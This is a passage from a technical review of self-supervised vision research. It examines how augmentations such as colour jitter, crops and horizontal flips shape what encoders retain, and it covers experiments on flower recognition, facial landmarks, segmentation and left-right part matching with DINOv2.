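Because high similarity is weak evidence of lost information, Ericsson and Gouk also tried to recover scene factors from the features. They used Causal3DIdent, a dataset of rendered scenes in which the object's position, rotation and colour, the lighting and the background are known exactly. Their regression was nonlinear, so a low R² is better evidence of loss than it would be with a linear probe.

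| Factor | R², spatial model | R², appearance model |
|---|---|---|
| Object colour | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Spotlight colour | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Background colour | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Object rotation, three axes | 0.62–0.67 | 0.79–0.84 |
| Object position, three axes | 0.84–0.91 | 0.91–0.97 |

Every factor became easier or harder to recover as predicted, but by very different amounts. The appearance model lost most of the information about the spotlight's colour but little about the background's, perhaps because the background fills so much of the picture. The spatial model still encoded position well, although its training crops constantly moved objects around the frame. A factor can remain easy to recover even when the augmentations vary it, so the list of augmentations alone is not enough to predict how much of that factor the encoder will lose.

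### Flowers, faces and bodies

LooC, an earlier method that keeps separate output spaces for different augmentations, had been tested only on recognition. Ericsson and Gouk added tasks that depend on location. Of their six tasks, three were classification, two were locating facial landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, and one was locating the joints of people playing sports. They froze each encoder and trained linear models on its features. The table gives accuracy for classification and R² for the other tasks.

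| Task | Untrained network | Trained with labels | Default | Spatial | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, objects | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Caltech101, objects | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Flowers, species | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| 300W, facial landmarks | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| CelebA, facial landmarks | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
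| Leeds Sports Pose, body joints | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The appearance model is no better than an untrained network at identifying flowers. Generally poor features don't fully explain this, since the model more than doubles the untrained network's accuracy on Caltech101. On 300W, which tests facial landmark prediction, it is far ahead of the default model, while the spatial model does worse than an untrained network. The network trained with labels, which also used crops and flips, does as badly as the spatial model. A user who needs facial landmarks would therefore get much worse results by choosing the encoder with the best recognition scores.

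The default model beats the spatial model on flower recognition by 9 percentage points, even though the spatial model was trained without colour augmentations and its features retain colour well. This result does not support the simple argument that colour jitter harms flower recognition. Removing the colour augmentations made recognition worse in general. The loss on Caltech101 was larger, at 22 points, so the retained colour may have compensated for some of the damage on flowers. Removing crops and flips harmed recognition even more, lowering Caltech101 accuracy by 30 points.

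On Leeds Sports Pose, the default model beats both specialists. Its lead is small given that scores varied by about 0.02 across the five data splits, and the gap between the two specialists is too small to interpret. Finding an elbow may require both tolerance of different clothes and lighting and precise spatial information, which would favour a mixture of augmentations. All scores on this task are low, perhaps partly because the features were taken after the network's average-pooling layer, which merges all locations in the image into one vector.

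### Replacing the colour augmentation

The spatial and default models differ in three augmentations. In *Planckian Jitter*, Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) changed only the colour augmentation and kept the crops, flips and blur. Their replacement relights a photograph as if it were lit by a glowing body at 3,000 to 15,000 kelvin, and also varies brightness and contrast. This may make a tomato look warmer or bluer, but not green.

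Researchers trained a small network on CIFAR-100, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in 100 classes, using SimSiam, a joint-embedding method that doesn't compare an image's views with other images. They then trained linear classifiers on CIFAR-100 and on flower photographs shrunk to the same size.

| Colour augmentation | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Flowers accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Default jitter and greyscale | 59.93% | 30.00% |
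| Default jitter without greyscale | 41.96% | 36.96% |
| None | 41.93% | 36.47% |
| Planckian Jitter | 47.31% | 42.75% |

Replacing the default with any of the alternatives lowers accuracy on CIFAR-100 and raises it on flowers. Task mismatch would produce this pattern, whereas a general decline in feature quality would lower both scores. When Zini and colleagues switched to Planckian Jitter, SimCLR, Barlow Twins and VICReg also lost accuracy on CIFAR-100 and gained it on flowers, although VICReg gained only 1.4 points.

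Planckian Jitter's advantage on flowers disappeared at normal resolution. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and images of 224 × 224 pixels, the default augmentation scored 93.16% on flowers and Planckian Jitter 90.29%. The default was also slightly ahead on fruit and vegetables. Planckian Jitter did better on bird species, 56.28% to 54.52%, and on textures, 77.42% to 71.44%. Zini and colleagues suggest that large images show enough shape and texture to identify a flower without much help from colour. This is consistent with Ericsson and Gouk's experiment, where the default model beat the spatial model on flowers. Whether losing colour information reduces accuracy on a task therefore depends on what other evidence the images contain, as well as on whether colour is informative.

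In another test, which varied the colour of the light, classifier accuracy with Planckian Jitter stayed stable from 4,000 to 14,000 kelvin, while accuracy with the default jitter fell as the light moved away from white. Large, unrealistic colour changes in training therefore removed useful colour information without making the classifier fully robust to realistic lighting.

### Joining the features of several encoders

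If two encoders keep different information, a user can run both on each image and concatenate their feature vectors. Ericsson and Gouk concatenated the features of their default, spatial and appearance models and trained one linear model on the result. Several encoders often outperform one even when they are all trained the same way, so they included two controls: three separately trained default models, and one default model with a network three times as wide.

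| Features | Flowers | 300W | CelebA | Leeds Sports Pose | Average of all six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One default model | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| One default model, three times as wide | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Three default models | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Spatial and appearance | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Default, spatial and appearance | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

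Ericsson and Gouk recommend the three-way combination to anyone who wants one set of features for many tasks. Its average is 0.04 higher than a single default model's, but combining three default models gives half of this gain. The other half comes from 300W, and without that task both combinations average 0.73. On CelebA and Leeds Sports Pose, most of the apparent benefit of mixing augmentations therefore comes from using three encoders.

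Combining features can also lower performance. The spatial model alone scored 0.74 on flowers, but adding the appearance model's features reduced the score to 0.68. On 300W, the appearance model alone did better than any combination. With limited labels, the linear model still gives some weight to irrelevant features, which hurts performance, as the theory of invariance also predicts.

Zini and colleagues found better evidence that differently trained encoders complement each other. At normal resolution, they combined a default encoder with a Planckian one and compared this mixed pair with a pair of default encoders. The mixed pair scored 80.49% on textures against 73.47% for the default pair, 60.70% on birds against 56.16%, and 74.73% on fruit and vegetables against 70.59%. Most of the gain over a single default encoder therefore came from the difference in augmentation. On flowers, the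 mixed pair led by less than a percentage point. Using the mixed pair also requires two training runs and twice as much computation per image as a single encoder.

### Difficulty and variety as rival explanations

Changing the augmentations also changes how hard the matching task is and how varied the training images are. The spatial model could match many views by colour without learning much about shape. The appearance model could match views by the position of outlines, which was the same in both views. It was also trained on the same central region of each photograph in all 200 epochs, while the other models were trained on new crops throughout. Its low recognition scores could be due mostly to an easy task and repetitive data rather than to invariance.

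Repetitive data is a less plausible explanation for the appearance model's success on 300W, where it beat the default model by 0.21. Results are similarly informative when performance rises on one task and falls on another, as in Zini and colleagues' low-resolution experiment. A drop on a single task is weaker evidence. An experimenter can separate the explanations by applying the same random colour change to both views, which keeps the images varied without rewarding the network for ignoring colour. Moutakanni and colleagues ran a control of this kind.

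The usefulness of an augmentation also depends on how the views already differ. In *A Mutual Information Perspective on Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models* (2025), a generative model produces views that already vary realistically in colour. Crops and flips were the only augmentations these views needed, and removing colour jitter and greyscale raised linear-probe accuracy in every case tested.

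*Exploring Data Augmentations on Self-/Semi-/Fully- Supervised Pre-trained Models* (Mo, Sun and Li, 2023) tests augmentations that hide or mix image content. Adding MixUp, which blends two photographs, to MoCo-v2 raised accuracy on a hundred ImageNet classes from 81.65% to 84.08%, while the paper's invariance score fell from 0.72 to 0.69. With CutMix, which pastes a patch of one photograph into another, accuracy was 83.51% and the score was 0.61. A higher score is therefore not a reliable sign of better features. The score also stayed at 0.72 when Mo and colleagues added labels to training, though accuracy rose by up to 3 points. It seems to reflect how strongly the augmentations alter an image more than what the encoder has learned, so we cannot use it to explain why MixUp helps.

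An experiment on zebrafish embryos illustrates the same difficulty. In *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation*, Lautenschlager, Hayot and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 with SwAV, which matches views by assigning them to the same cluster. They started with crops alone and added 15 other augmentations one at a time. A linear probe then sorted the embryos into ten types, such as normal, dead or affected by a particular drug. Its accuracy was 72.1% with crops alone, 76.6% once flips and rotation were added, and 84.1% with seven augmentations. Accuracy peaked at 85.7% with eight and fell to 82.7% with the full list.

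Lautenschlager and colleagues conclude that the number of augmentations matters more than which ones they are. If true, this would suggest that difficulty and variety matter more than specific invariances, but the experiment cannot establish it. They added the augmentations in a single order, so one added late might have helped just as much if added early. They trained each model once and tested it on 781 images, so an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the changes in accuracy after the seventh augmentation are too small to distinguish from chance. They also used only one set of labels, so the experiment could not show whether an augmentation helps one task and hurts another.

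*The Efficacy of Semantics-Preserving Transformations in Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Ultrasound* (2025) reports an experiment that removed one augmentation at a time before pretraining on lung scans, then tested the models on two tasks. Which augmentation was removed significantly affected both tasks with a standard list of augmentations, but only one task with an alternative list called AugUS-O. The importance of an augmentation therefore depended on the task and on the other augmentations in the list.

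### What a crop teaches depends on the photograph

In *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020) examined which invariances useful for recognising objects MoCo-v2 learns. For each type of object, they found the ten units in the network that responded to it most consistently while one factor changed, and expressed this consistency as a percentage of the maximum possible. MoCo-v2 scored higher than a network trained with labels when objects were partly hidden by other things (84.19% against 80.89%), but lower when the viewpoint changed (85.15% against 89.54%) and across different objects of the same kind (62.49% against 66.11%).

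Cropping accounts for the advantage on partly hidden objects, because matching two parts of the same object trains the network to recognize it when only part is visible. Standard augmentations never show the object from another side, and the contrastive loss pushes the representations of different chairs apart even though they belong to the same class. This comparison changes the whole training method, so it supports the explanation but does not isolate the effect of cropping.

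Purushwalkam and Gupta's next experiment kept the augmentations fixed and changed the photographs. Two crops of an ImageNet picture usually show the same object, because most of the pictures have one object near the centre, whereas two crops of a living room may show a sofa and a table. They trained one MoCo-v2 encoder on 118,000 everyday scenes from the COCO dataset and another on the same number of single objects cut out of COCO scenes. On isolated objects from another dataset, the encoder trained on single objects scored 75.29 out of 100 and the one trained on scenes scored 71.94. On whole scenes, the encoder trained on scenes did better, scoring 64.39 against 59.6.

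An encoder that treats sofas and tables alike can still do well on whole scenes, where the two often appear together. The greater variety in whole scenes may also have helped, because the cut-out objects contained far fewer pixels. In either case, the same crop augmentation produced features suited to different tasks, depending on the photographs.

Purushwalkam and Gupta also replaced some of the artificial variation with real movement. They trained on pairs of video frames at least 40 frames apart, so objects had time to turn, change shape or move behind something. Using whole frames raised the viewpoint score from 81.55% to 83.87%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 30.33% to 29.34%. When they also tracked regions through the video and paired each with its later appearance, the viewpoint score reached 84.97% and ImageNet accuracy 36.51%. In these experiments, greater viewpoint invariance came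 with better recognition only when the two views were also likely to contain the same object.

### Gains and losses within one accuracy score

Average accuracy can hide effects on individual classes. In *No Free Lunch in Self Supervised Representation Learning*, Bendidi, Bardes and colleagues (2023) trained 12 self-supervised methods on CIFAR-10 and varied how often training changed an image's hue, from never to always. Overall accuracy changed little. For SimCLR, it averaged 90.16% with a standard deviation of 0.87 points across the settings, and the largest standard deviation for any method was 1.9 points.

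Individual classes changed much more, and sometimes in opposite directions. With VICReg, smaller crops improved recognition of caterpillars but worsened recognition of crocodiles. Bendidi, Bardes and colleagues (2024) explain the difference in a later version, *Exploring self-supervised learning biases for microscopy image representation*. A caterpillar looks much the same along its whole body, so a small piece is enough to identify it. A small crop of a crocodile may show only its tail, which resembles a snake.

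To find out how common such conflicts are, the researchers counted the classes whose accuracy fell as another class's accuracy rose. When they varied the strength of the hue changes on CIFAR-100, many classes met this condition, and the proportion was similar for three network designs. The count probably overstates the problem, since each class has 99 others to conflict with and some of these correlations will arise by chance. It also does not measure how much accuracy a class loses. The caterpillar example is more convincing because it has a plausible mechanism and the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds.

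Larger changes to the augmentations can remove much of the information a task needs. Bendidi and colleagues trained MoCo-v2 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with two different sets of augmentations. A linear probe on the features identified 99.6% of the digits when the augmentations were padding, colour inversion, crops and rotations of up to 25 degrees. Accuracy fell to 62.1% when they were flips, crops, random erasing and rotations of up to 180 degrees, which can turn a 6 into a 9. The second encoder still sorted the images into fairly distinct groups, which seemed to reflect the thickness and flow of the writing, but the researchers judged this by eye because they had no labels for handwriting style.

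Strong rotation had the opposite effect on microscope images of cells. Bendidi and colleagues grouped the images by their features and measured how well the groups separated untreated cells from drug-treated ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing a slight random crop with rotation through any angle raised the score for the drug nocodazole from 0.19 to 0.37, and the scores for two other drugs rose by similar amounts. A cell has no natural way up, so ignoring its orientation loses no useful information, while a crop can cut off useful detail at the edge. Training one encoder with two losses, each with its own list of augmentations, raised the nocodazole score to 0.51, compared with 0.39 for a network trained with labels on ImageNet. However, the researchers chose the balance between the two losses that gave the best separation, which means they used the treatment labels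 to tune a method that is meant to work without them.

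## Horizontal flips, segmentation and telling left from right

A common claim is that invariance to horizontal flips helps classification but harms segmentation. Gupta and colleagues make it in their introduction, where they call sensitivity to flips "crucial" for segmentation. They cite no source for this. Their next sentence cites two earlier papers, but for the broader point that different tasks need encoders trained with different augmentations. One of them, the LooC paper, reports tests only on recognition, as Ericsson and Gouk noted. Gupta and colleagues do not test the claim either. Their experiments evaluate ContextSSL, a method that adapts its invariances to examples of the task, on rendered objects and CIFAR-10. The transformations are rotation, colour, crops and blur, and none of the tasks is segmentation.

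Flips help classification modestly, and removing them lowered SimCLR's ImageNet accuracy by about one percentage point. Wallace and Hariharan (2020), in *Extending and Analyzing Self-Supervised Learning Across Domains*, looked at images where flips seem riskier, because a mirrored traffic sign can mean the opposite of the original. They trained small networks with and without flips on traffic signs, house numbers and handwritten characters, then trained linear classifiers on the frozen features. For one of their methods, instance discrimination, a forerunner of SimCLR that treats every image as its own class, flips raised accuracy from 39% to 43% on traffic signs and from 34% to 37% on house numbers, but lowered it from 47% to 45% on characters.

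These differences are small, given that they come from single runs. Few of the classes turn into another class when mirrored, so the test could not have revealed much harm. The largest change came from a different method, in which the network reassembles scrambled pieces of an image. Without flips, its accuracy on house numbers fell from 55% to 26%. Wallace and Hariharan suspect the flips had blocked a simpler way to solve the puzzle, much as colour jitter blocks the histogram shortcut.

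### Three ways for features to respond to a flip

The claim about segmentation is harder to assess, because "flip invariance" can mean different things for a single vector and for a map of dense features. Let M stand for the flip, so that Mx is the mirrored image and Mp is where the point p ends up. An encoder can then have any of these properties:

- **The image-level vector ignores the flip:** f(Mx) = f(x).
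- **The dense features move but keep their values:** F(Mx)(Mp) = F(x)(p). The vector that described the cat's ear still describes it, at the ear's new location.
- **Part of each dense feature changes sign:** some coordinates follow the rule above, while others obey O(Mx)(Mp) = −O(x)(p).

Both dense properties are forms of equivariance in the strict sense, because the flip changes the feature map by a fixed rule. The rule moves the vectors and, in the last case, also multiplies some coordinates by −1.

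A row of five pixels is enough to show the difference. The row represents a crude face with two bright eyes, and every pixel outside it has the value zero.

| Location | Edge | Eye | Nose | Eye | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Sum of the two neighbours | 9 | 4 | 18 | 4 | 9 |
| Right neighbour minus left neighbour | 9 | 4 | 0 | −4 | −9 |

A flip moves the sum to the mirrored position without changing its value, which is 4 at both eyes. The difference also changes sign, and is 4 at one eye and −4 at the other. It averages to zero over this row, as it does over any row whose two end pixels are equally bright. An encoder that computes both numbers at each location and then averages each over all locations therefore produces an image-level vector that is exactly unchanged by flips, although its dense features still differ between the two eyes.

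SimCLR and MoCo-v2 apply their loss to one vector per view, computed from averaged features. Training with flips pushes this vector to stay the same when the image is flipped, but the loss does not require the dense features to lose the part that changes sign under a flip. Training may still remove that part, since a feature that always averages to zero does nothing to lower the loss, but experiments would have to test this.

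### Which labels survive

Suppose an image is its own mirror image, so that Mx = x, and the dense features move with the flip but keep their values. Then

F(x)(p) = F(Mx)(Mp) = F(x)(Mp).

The first step applies the definition of the property, and the second replaces Mx with x. Every point therefore has the same features as its mirror point, so a classifier that labels each location from its features must give both points the same label.

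Segmentation with a label such as "cat" needs features that move with the image when it is flipped but keep their values, because both halves of a cat are labelled "cat" and the correct segmentation of a mirrored photograph is the mirrored segmentation. These features cause errors with labels such as "left ear" or "left kidney", because the classifier gives the left and right structures the same label and can be right about at most one of them.

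Flip-invariant features can still distinguish left from right in real images in two ways. The first is by using asymmetry elsewhere in the image. The liver lies mostly on the right side of the body, so the features of a kidney could encode whether it is on the same side as the liver. A flip moves the liver too, so this information doesn't change. This does not work for a scan cropped tightly around the kidneys, or for a photo of a cat, which has no comparable asymmetry visible from the outside.

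The other is position. If every scan has the same orientation, a segmentation network that encodes each location's position in the image can label one half "left" and the other "right". This fails in photographs when the viewpoint changes. A cat's left ear is on the left of the picture when the cat is seen from behind, and on the right when it faces the camera.

Training with horizontal flips could hurt segmentation when the labels distinguish left from right, provided that it removes the part of the dense features that changes sign under a flip. For other labels, there is no reason in principle to expect harm.

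### Segmentation with ordinary class labels

Huo, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Contrastive Learning*, came closest to testing the first claim. They added a second output to MoCo-v2. The usual output is a vector of 128 numbers computed from averaged features. The new one, the spatial branch, combines features from four stages of the network into a 14 × 14 grid, or 196 more numbers. The contrastive loss uses both outputs, joined into one vector. After 200 epochs of ordinary MoCo-v2 training and 200 with the spatial branch, they discarded both outputs and fine-tuned the whole network on COCO.

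The scores are average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how accurately the network finds and outlines objects. The network scored 40.0 on detection and 36.4 on segmentation when pretrained without flips, and 39.6 and 36.0 when pretrained with them. On LVIS, a dataset with many rare categories, flips lowered the segmentation score by 0.5.

The spatial branch probably explains the drop in performance. The contrastive loss compares the two grids cell by cell, so after a flip it compares the left side of one view with the right side of the other. The easiest way to make them agree is to learn a feature map that stays in place when the image flips. This differs from all three properties above and is bad for segmentation, where the output has to move with the object. Huo and colleagues similarly explain that flips create a mismatch between the spatial features, and they present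 the result as a change their method makes to the choice of augmentations.

The LVIS scores fit this reading. Their method scored 25.5 without flips, so it must have scored about 25.0 with them, while plain MoCo-v2, trained with flips, scored 25.3. Adding the spatial branch to flips was apparently slightly worse than using flips alone. They did not train plain MoCo-v2 without flips, which is the comparison needed to support the general claim.

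The effect is also small compared with that of ordinary changes in training. Doubling the length of the second stage lowered both COCO scores by 0.3. Fine-tuning for longer mattered more. Their method led plain MoCo-v2 by 0.8 on detection and 0.7 on segmentation with the shorter of two fine-tuning schedules, but by only 0.2 and 0.1 with the longer one. The network could mostly learn from COCO's labels whatever spatial information the pretraining had failed to provide.

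Sharma and Marin (2026), in *Subimage Overlap Prediction*, tested flips with a different training task. They cut a small square out of an aerial photograph and trained a network to mark where it came from. In some versions they flipped the square horizontally or vertically, independently of the photograph, or changed its colours. They then fine-tuned each network to label every pixel by land cover, such as woodland, water or buildings. They scored the networks by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover.

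| Augmentations in pretraining | Locating the square | Land-cover segmentation, best validation score |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining on this task | – | 0.6159 |
| None | 0.9605 | 0.6324 |
| Flips | 0.9434 | 0.6331 |
| Colour jitter | 0.8052 | 0.6226 |
| Flips and colour jitter | 0.7159 | 0.6247 |

To find a mirrored square in the original photograph, the network has to recognise the same patch of ground in both orientations. This should reward flip-invariant dense features more directly than joint-embedding training does, but it made no visible difference to segmentation. Colour jitter lowered the segmentation score by about 0.01, and even that is a small difference for single runs.

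This is unsurprising for land cover, because a wood seen from above has no left or right side and a mirrored aerial photograph looks like any other. The networks also started from DINOv2 weights, which had been trained with flips, and fine-tuning updated all the weights. The result shows that flips can be harmless in segmentation, but it cannot rule out harm in a network trained from scratch and used frozen.

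### Bodies with two similar sides

Medical images should be a harder case. The two lungs look roughly alike in a chest X-ray, and so do the two halves of a brain scan, and a difference between the sides is often the sign of disease. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror-Fusion Attention for Reflection-Aware Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, argue that strict flip invariance can suppress such differences. Their method keeps the standard augmentations and adds a second kind of training pair:

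1. Split the image near its vertical midline and flip the right half, so that the two halves line up.
2. Run both halves through the first eight of the network's twelve blocks.
3. Apply two losses that pull matching locations, and the averages of the two halves, towards each other.
4. Let each half take in information from the other through an attention module, then run the remaining blocks and apply the usual self-supervised loss.

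For the left half, the module computes

Z_L = X_L + α(g ⊙ A) + γ(X_L − X_R).

X_L and X_R are the features of the two halves, and A is the information the left half takes from the right. The gate g is small where the halves differ, which limits the exchange there. The last term adds the difference between the halves, which changes sign if they are swapped. The constants α and γ are learned. After training, the module is removed, and the encoder processes whole images as usual.

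Li and colleagues pretrained three methods with and without these additions. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with 14 labels, they report AUROC as a percentage. AUROC is the probability that a case with a given finding scores higher than a case without it. On BraTS, where the task is to outline parts of brain tumours, they report the Dice score, an overlap measure from 0 to 1.

| Base method | CheXpert, linear probe | CheXpert, fine-tuned | BraTS |
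|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 80.12 → 80.35 | 84.72 → 85.96 | 0.827 → 0.836 |
| MoCo-v3 | 78.94 → 79.51 | 83.94 → 84.50 | 0.817 → 0.825 |
| MAE | 77.86 → 78.92 | 81.62 → 82.31 | 0.843 → 0.851 |

Every score rises, but the BraTS gains are smaller than the standard deviation across three runs (0.011 to 0.018). Li and colleagues describe the linear-probe gains on CheXpert as small and mixed, because another measure, F1, fell slightly for MoCo-v3. They claim a better starting point for fine-tuning rather than better frozen features.

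The gains probably don't come from undoing flip invariance. MAE is not trained to match an image to its flipped copy, yet it gains about as much on BraTS as DINO and MoCo-v3 do. The fine-tuned DINO model also became more consistent under flips, with its predictions for an X-ray and its mirror image agreeing in 92.4% of cases, up from 90.5%. Two of the added losses also reward similarity between the sides, which is unlikely to protect asymmetry.

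An ablation suggests that most of the method's gain comes from combining its parts. For fine-tuned DINO on CheXpert, the similarity losses alone raised the score from 84.72 to 84.99, the attention module alone raised it to 84.86, and the two together raised it to 85.96. Li and colleagues did not test the difference term by itself or train a baseline without flips.

The medical labels don't specify sides either. CheXpert labels record that a finding is present but not which lung it is in, and BraTS labels mark the parts of a tumour wherever it is. Only one of the paper's tasks, WFLW, depends on side. It involves locating 98 landmarks on each face, including the corners of each eye. The ordinary DINO model, trained with flips and then fine-tuned, had a normalised error of 4.61%, and the mirror-fusion version had 4.46%. With errors this small, the models can't often be confusing the two eyes.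 In mostly upright faces seen from the front, position is enough to tell them apart.

### Matching a left paw to a left paw

Researchers use semantic correspondence to test whether dense features distinguish left from right when position is unreliable. The task is to take a point on one object, such as a cat's left front paw, and find the same part in a photograph of another cat. The simplest method needs no further training and picks the location whose features are most similar to those of the starting point. A match counts as correct if its distance from the right place is within 10% of the object's size.

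Zhang, Herrmann and colleagues (2023), in *Telling Left from Right*, separated out the points that have a visible look-alike in the second photograph of a pair, such as one paw among four. These make up 59.6% of the points in SPair-71k, a standard set of image pairs. DINOv2 correctly matched 53.9% of all points but only 42.0% of those with a look-alike.

They also tested whether the features reveal which way an animal faces. They compared 100 photographs of cats with generated template images in known poses and chose the pose with the most similar features. DINOv2's features distinguished front from back every time, but left from right in only 63.8% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Training with horizontal flips would produce this pattern, because a flip makes a left-facing cat face right but doesn't turn its front into its back.

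Other results in the paper make that explanation less certain. Features from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that isn't trained to match flipped copies, distinguished left from right in 95.7% of cases. Yet DIFT, a matching method that uses diffusion features, fell from 52.9% overall to 42.5% on points with look-alikes, nearly the same drop as DINOv2. Information about which way a cat faces was evidently not enough to match its paws, so flip training can't be the whole reason DINOv2 fails to match them.

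Zhang and colleagues found almost no gap between the two kinds of points for potted plants and televisions, which appear in similar poses in most photographs. When two objects have the same pose, the correct part is on the same side in both pictures, so a method can find it by position alone.

### Even and odd features

Wang (2026), in *When Position Favors the Wrong Part*, separates these possibilities and finds that confusion between the two sides is a large part of the problem. On SPair-71k, 32.0% of DINOv2's matching errors are swaps, or matches to the corresponding part on the wrong side.

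Wang's main test replaces the search with a choice between two locations. It takes a part in one photograph, gives the locations of the same part and its left-right counterpart in another, and checks which of the two has features more similar to the original part's. Guessing scores 50%. The test uses 28,978 cases in which both parts are visible and well apart.

Wang also splits the features into two components. The encoder processes an image and its mirror image, and F̃(x)(p) = F(Mx)(Mp) is the feature of the same piece of the object in the mirrored version. The even and odd components are

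E = ½(F + F̃) and O = ½(F − F̃).

A flip leaves the even component unchanged and reverses the sign of the odd component, so together they give the encoder the third property in the list above. If the odd component is zero everywhere, the encoder has the second property.

Wang proves that the even component can do no better than guessing in this test, if mirrored target photographs are as common as unmirrored ones. The argument can be followed with a cat's ears:

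1. The query is a left ear in one photograph. The even features of the target photograph are more similar to it at one ear than at the other.
2. Flip the target photograph. The even features move with the ears and keep their values, so the same ear still wins.
3. In the mirrored photograph, what was the left ear now looks like a right ear, so the two labels change places.
4. A correct answer has become a wrong one, or the reverse.

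Each photograph and its mirror image therefore contribute one correct answer between them, or half a point each in a tie, so the accuracy is one half. This extends the earlier derivation to collections that are symmetric as a whole, even if no single image is. For the odd component, flipping a photograph changes the sign of both similarity scores and swaps the labels, so the answers for the photograph and its mirror image are either both right or both wrong.

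Measurements across four models and two datasets agree, with the even component scoring between 49.8% and 50.9%. Wang also made DINOv2's position codes and first-layer filters mirror-symmetric, so the network could not tell an image from its reflection. The accuracy of the full features fell from 58.54% to 50.74%. But ordinary matching also fell, from 57.04% to 10.81%, so the change badly damaged the network, and the result gives little evidence of how a network that had learned to work under this constraint would perform.

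Unaltered DINOv2 features nearly keep their values when an image is flipped. The odd component typically accounts for 4.8% of a feature's squared length, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between F and F̃. How useful this small component is for telling left from right depends on what it contains. In MARCO, a version of DINOv2 adapted for matching, the odd component is even smaller, at 3.9%, but it identifies the correct side 95.4% of the time, compared with 70.7% in DINOv2.

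### Position in place of side

A feature that records only how far a point lies to the left or right of the object's centre also changes sign under a flip. The odd component can therefore score well without encoding which side of the animal a part belongs to. To test for this, Wang separated cases where position favours the correct part from cases where it favours the wrong one. The main criterion is whether the two points lie on the same side of the objects' bounding boxes. A stricter one requires five measures of position to favour the wrong part.

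| Features compared | All cases | Position favours the wrong part | All five measures favour the wrong part |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, full | 58.57% | 33.64% | 21.27% |
| DINOv2, odd | 70.66% | 17.68% | 2.98% |
| DINOv2, odd, minus its average at each location | 70.26% | 49.20% | 47.08% |
| DINOv3, odd | 77.33% | 27.86% | 13.07% |
| MARCO, odd | 95.36% | 89.47% | 89.74% |
| Horizontal position within the box, no features | 70.26% | 9.85% | 0.00% |

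Overall, DINOv2's odd component is barely better than a rule that uses only horizontal position. When position is misleading, the component is wrong more than 80% of the time.

Cases with misleading position could be harder for other reasons, such as a larger difference in viewpoint, so Wang compared the two conditions within the same target photograph and the same pair of parts. DINOv2's odd component scored 86.66% when position favoured the correct part and 19.63% when it favoured the other. MARCO's scored 95.27% and 86.16%. DINOv2 also showed a large drop at each of the dataset's three levels of viewpoint difference.

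Flip invariance alone cannot explain a score of 19.63%. If training with flips had only erased the difference between left and right, DINOv2 would score 50%, as the even component does. Because the score is so far below 50%, the features must contain a cue that favors the wrong answer. The cue seems to be which side of the object a part is on, as the viewer sees it, because shifting the whole picture within its frame changed the odd component's accuracy by less than half a point. DINOv2 matches the ear on the viewer's left in one image to the ear on the viewer's left in the other, which is correct when both cats face the same way.

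DINOv2's features probably also contain some information about the animal's own side. In the 9,899 cases where the box measure favoured neither part, DINOv2's odd component still scored 70.25%, compared with 60.06% for the best of the five position measures. Subtracting the component's average value at each location, which removes a constant effect of position, raised its score in the misleading cases from 17.68% to 49.20%. This removes the systematic error, but the features still do no better than guessing in these cases, where they are most needed.

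The same weakness appears when the odd component helps to choose among DINOv2's five best matches. It raised matching accuracy on all points from 57.04% to 59.43%. Where all five measures of position were misleading, it raised accuracy from 11.92% to 21.89%, but reversing its sign raised accuracy to 22.84%, so the gain in these cases came from switching away from a bad first choice rather than from identifying the correct side.

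### Recovering the side with further training

Much of the missing information can be recovered by training on top of the features. MARCO ends with a small learned module that enlarges its feature map. In the cases with misleading position, the odd component scored 34.12% before this module and 89.47% after it. When the enlarged map was averaged back to its original size, the score was still 88.84%. The module's only input is the smaller map, so that map must already have encoded the side, in a form that simple similarity did not detect. MARCO's network had already been adapted for matching, so the result does not directly apply to DINOv2 as released.

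Zhang and colleagues used a similar approach with labelled points. They kept DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion frozen and trained a five-million-parameter module on their combined features. Training raised accuracy on points with look-alikes from 49.3% to 77.4%. Some of the information about side may have come from Stable Diffusion, which was already good at detecting which way a cat faces. Zhang's full system scored 81.62% in Wang's test when position favoured the wrong part, so it had learned more than position. Wang also describes Pix2LR, which learns to predict left or right for every pixel, and χ, which compares features from original and mirrored images to learn descriptors of handedness for three-dimensional shapes.

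### How much of this is due to flips

None of the matching studies compares DINOv2 with a version trained on the same images without flips, so they do not show how much of its difficulty comes from flip augmentation. The other models' scores in Wang's comparison suggest that flips are not the only cause. CLIP, which learns by matching photographs to captions, scored 50.01% with its full features, lower than DINOv2, and a ResNet-50 scored 53.66%. However, these models differ from DINOv2 in so many ways that this comparison cannot isolate the effect of flips either.

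Ericsson and Gouk's appearance model, which beat their default model on facial landmarks, is the closest to a controlled test of removing flips. But its training also left out random crops, which teach a network to ignore position, and landmark tasks need position information whether or not the landmarks come in pairs. A test that would separate the two effects is to remove only the flip, then compare frozen features on parts with labels that specify left or right and parts with labels that don't.

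## Benchmarks with known rotation and colour: invariant against equivariant methods

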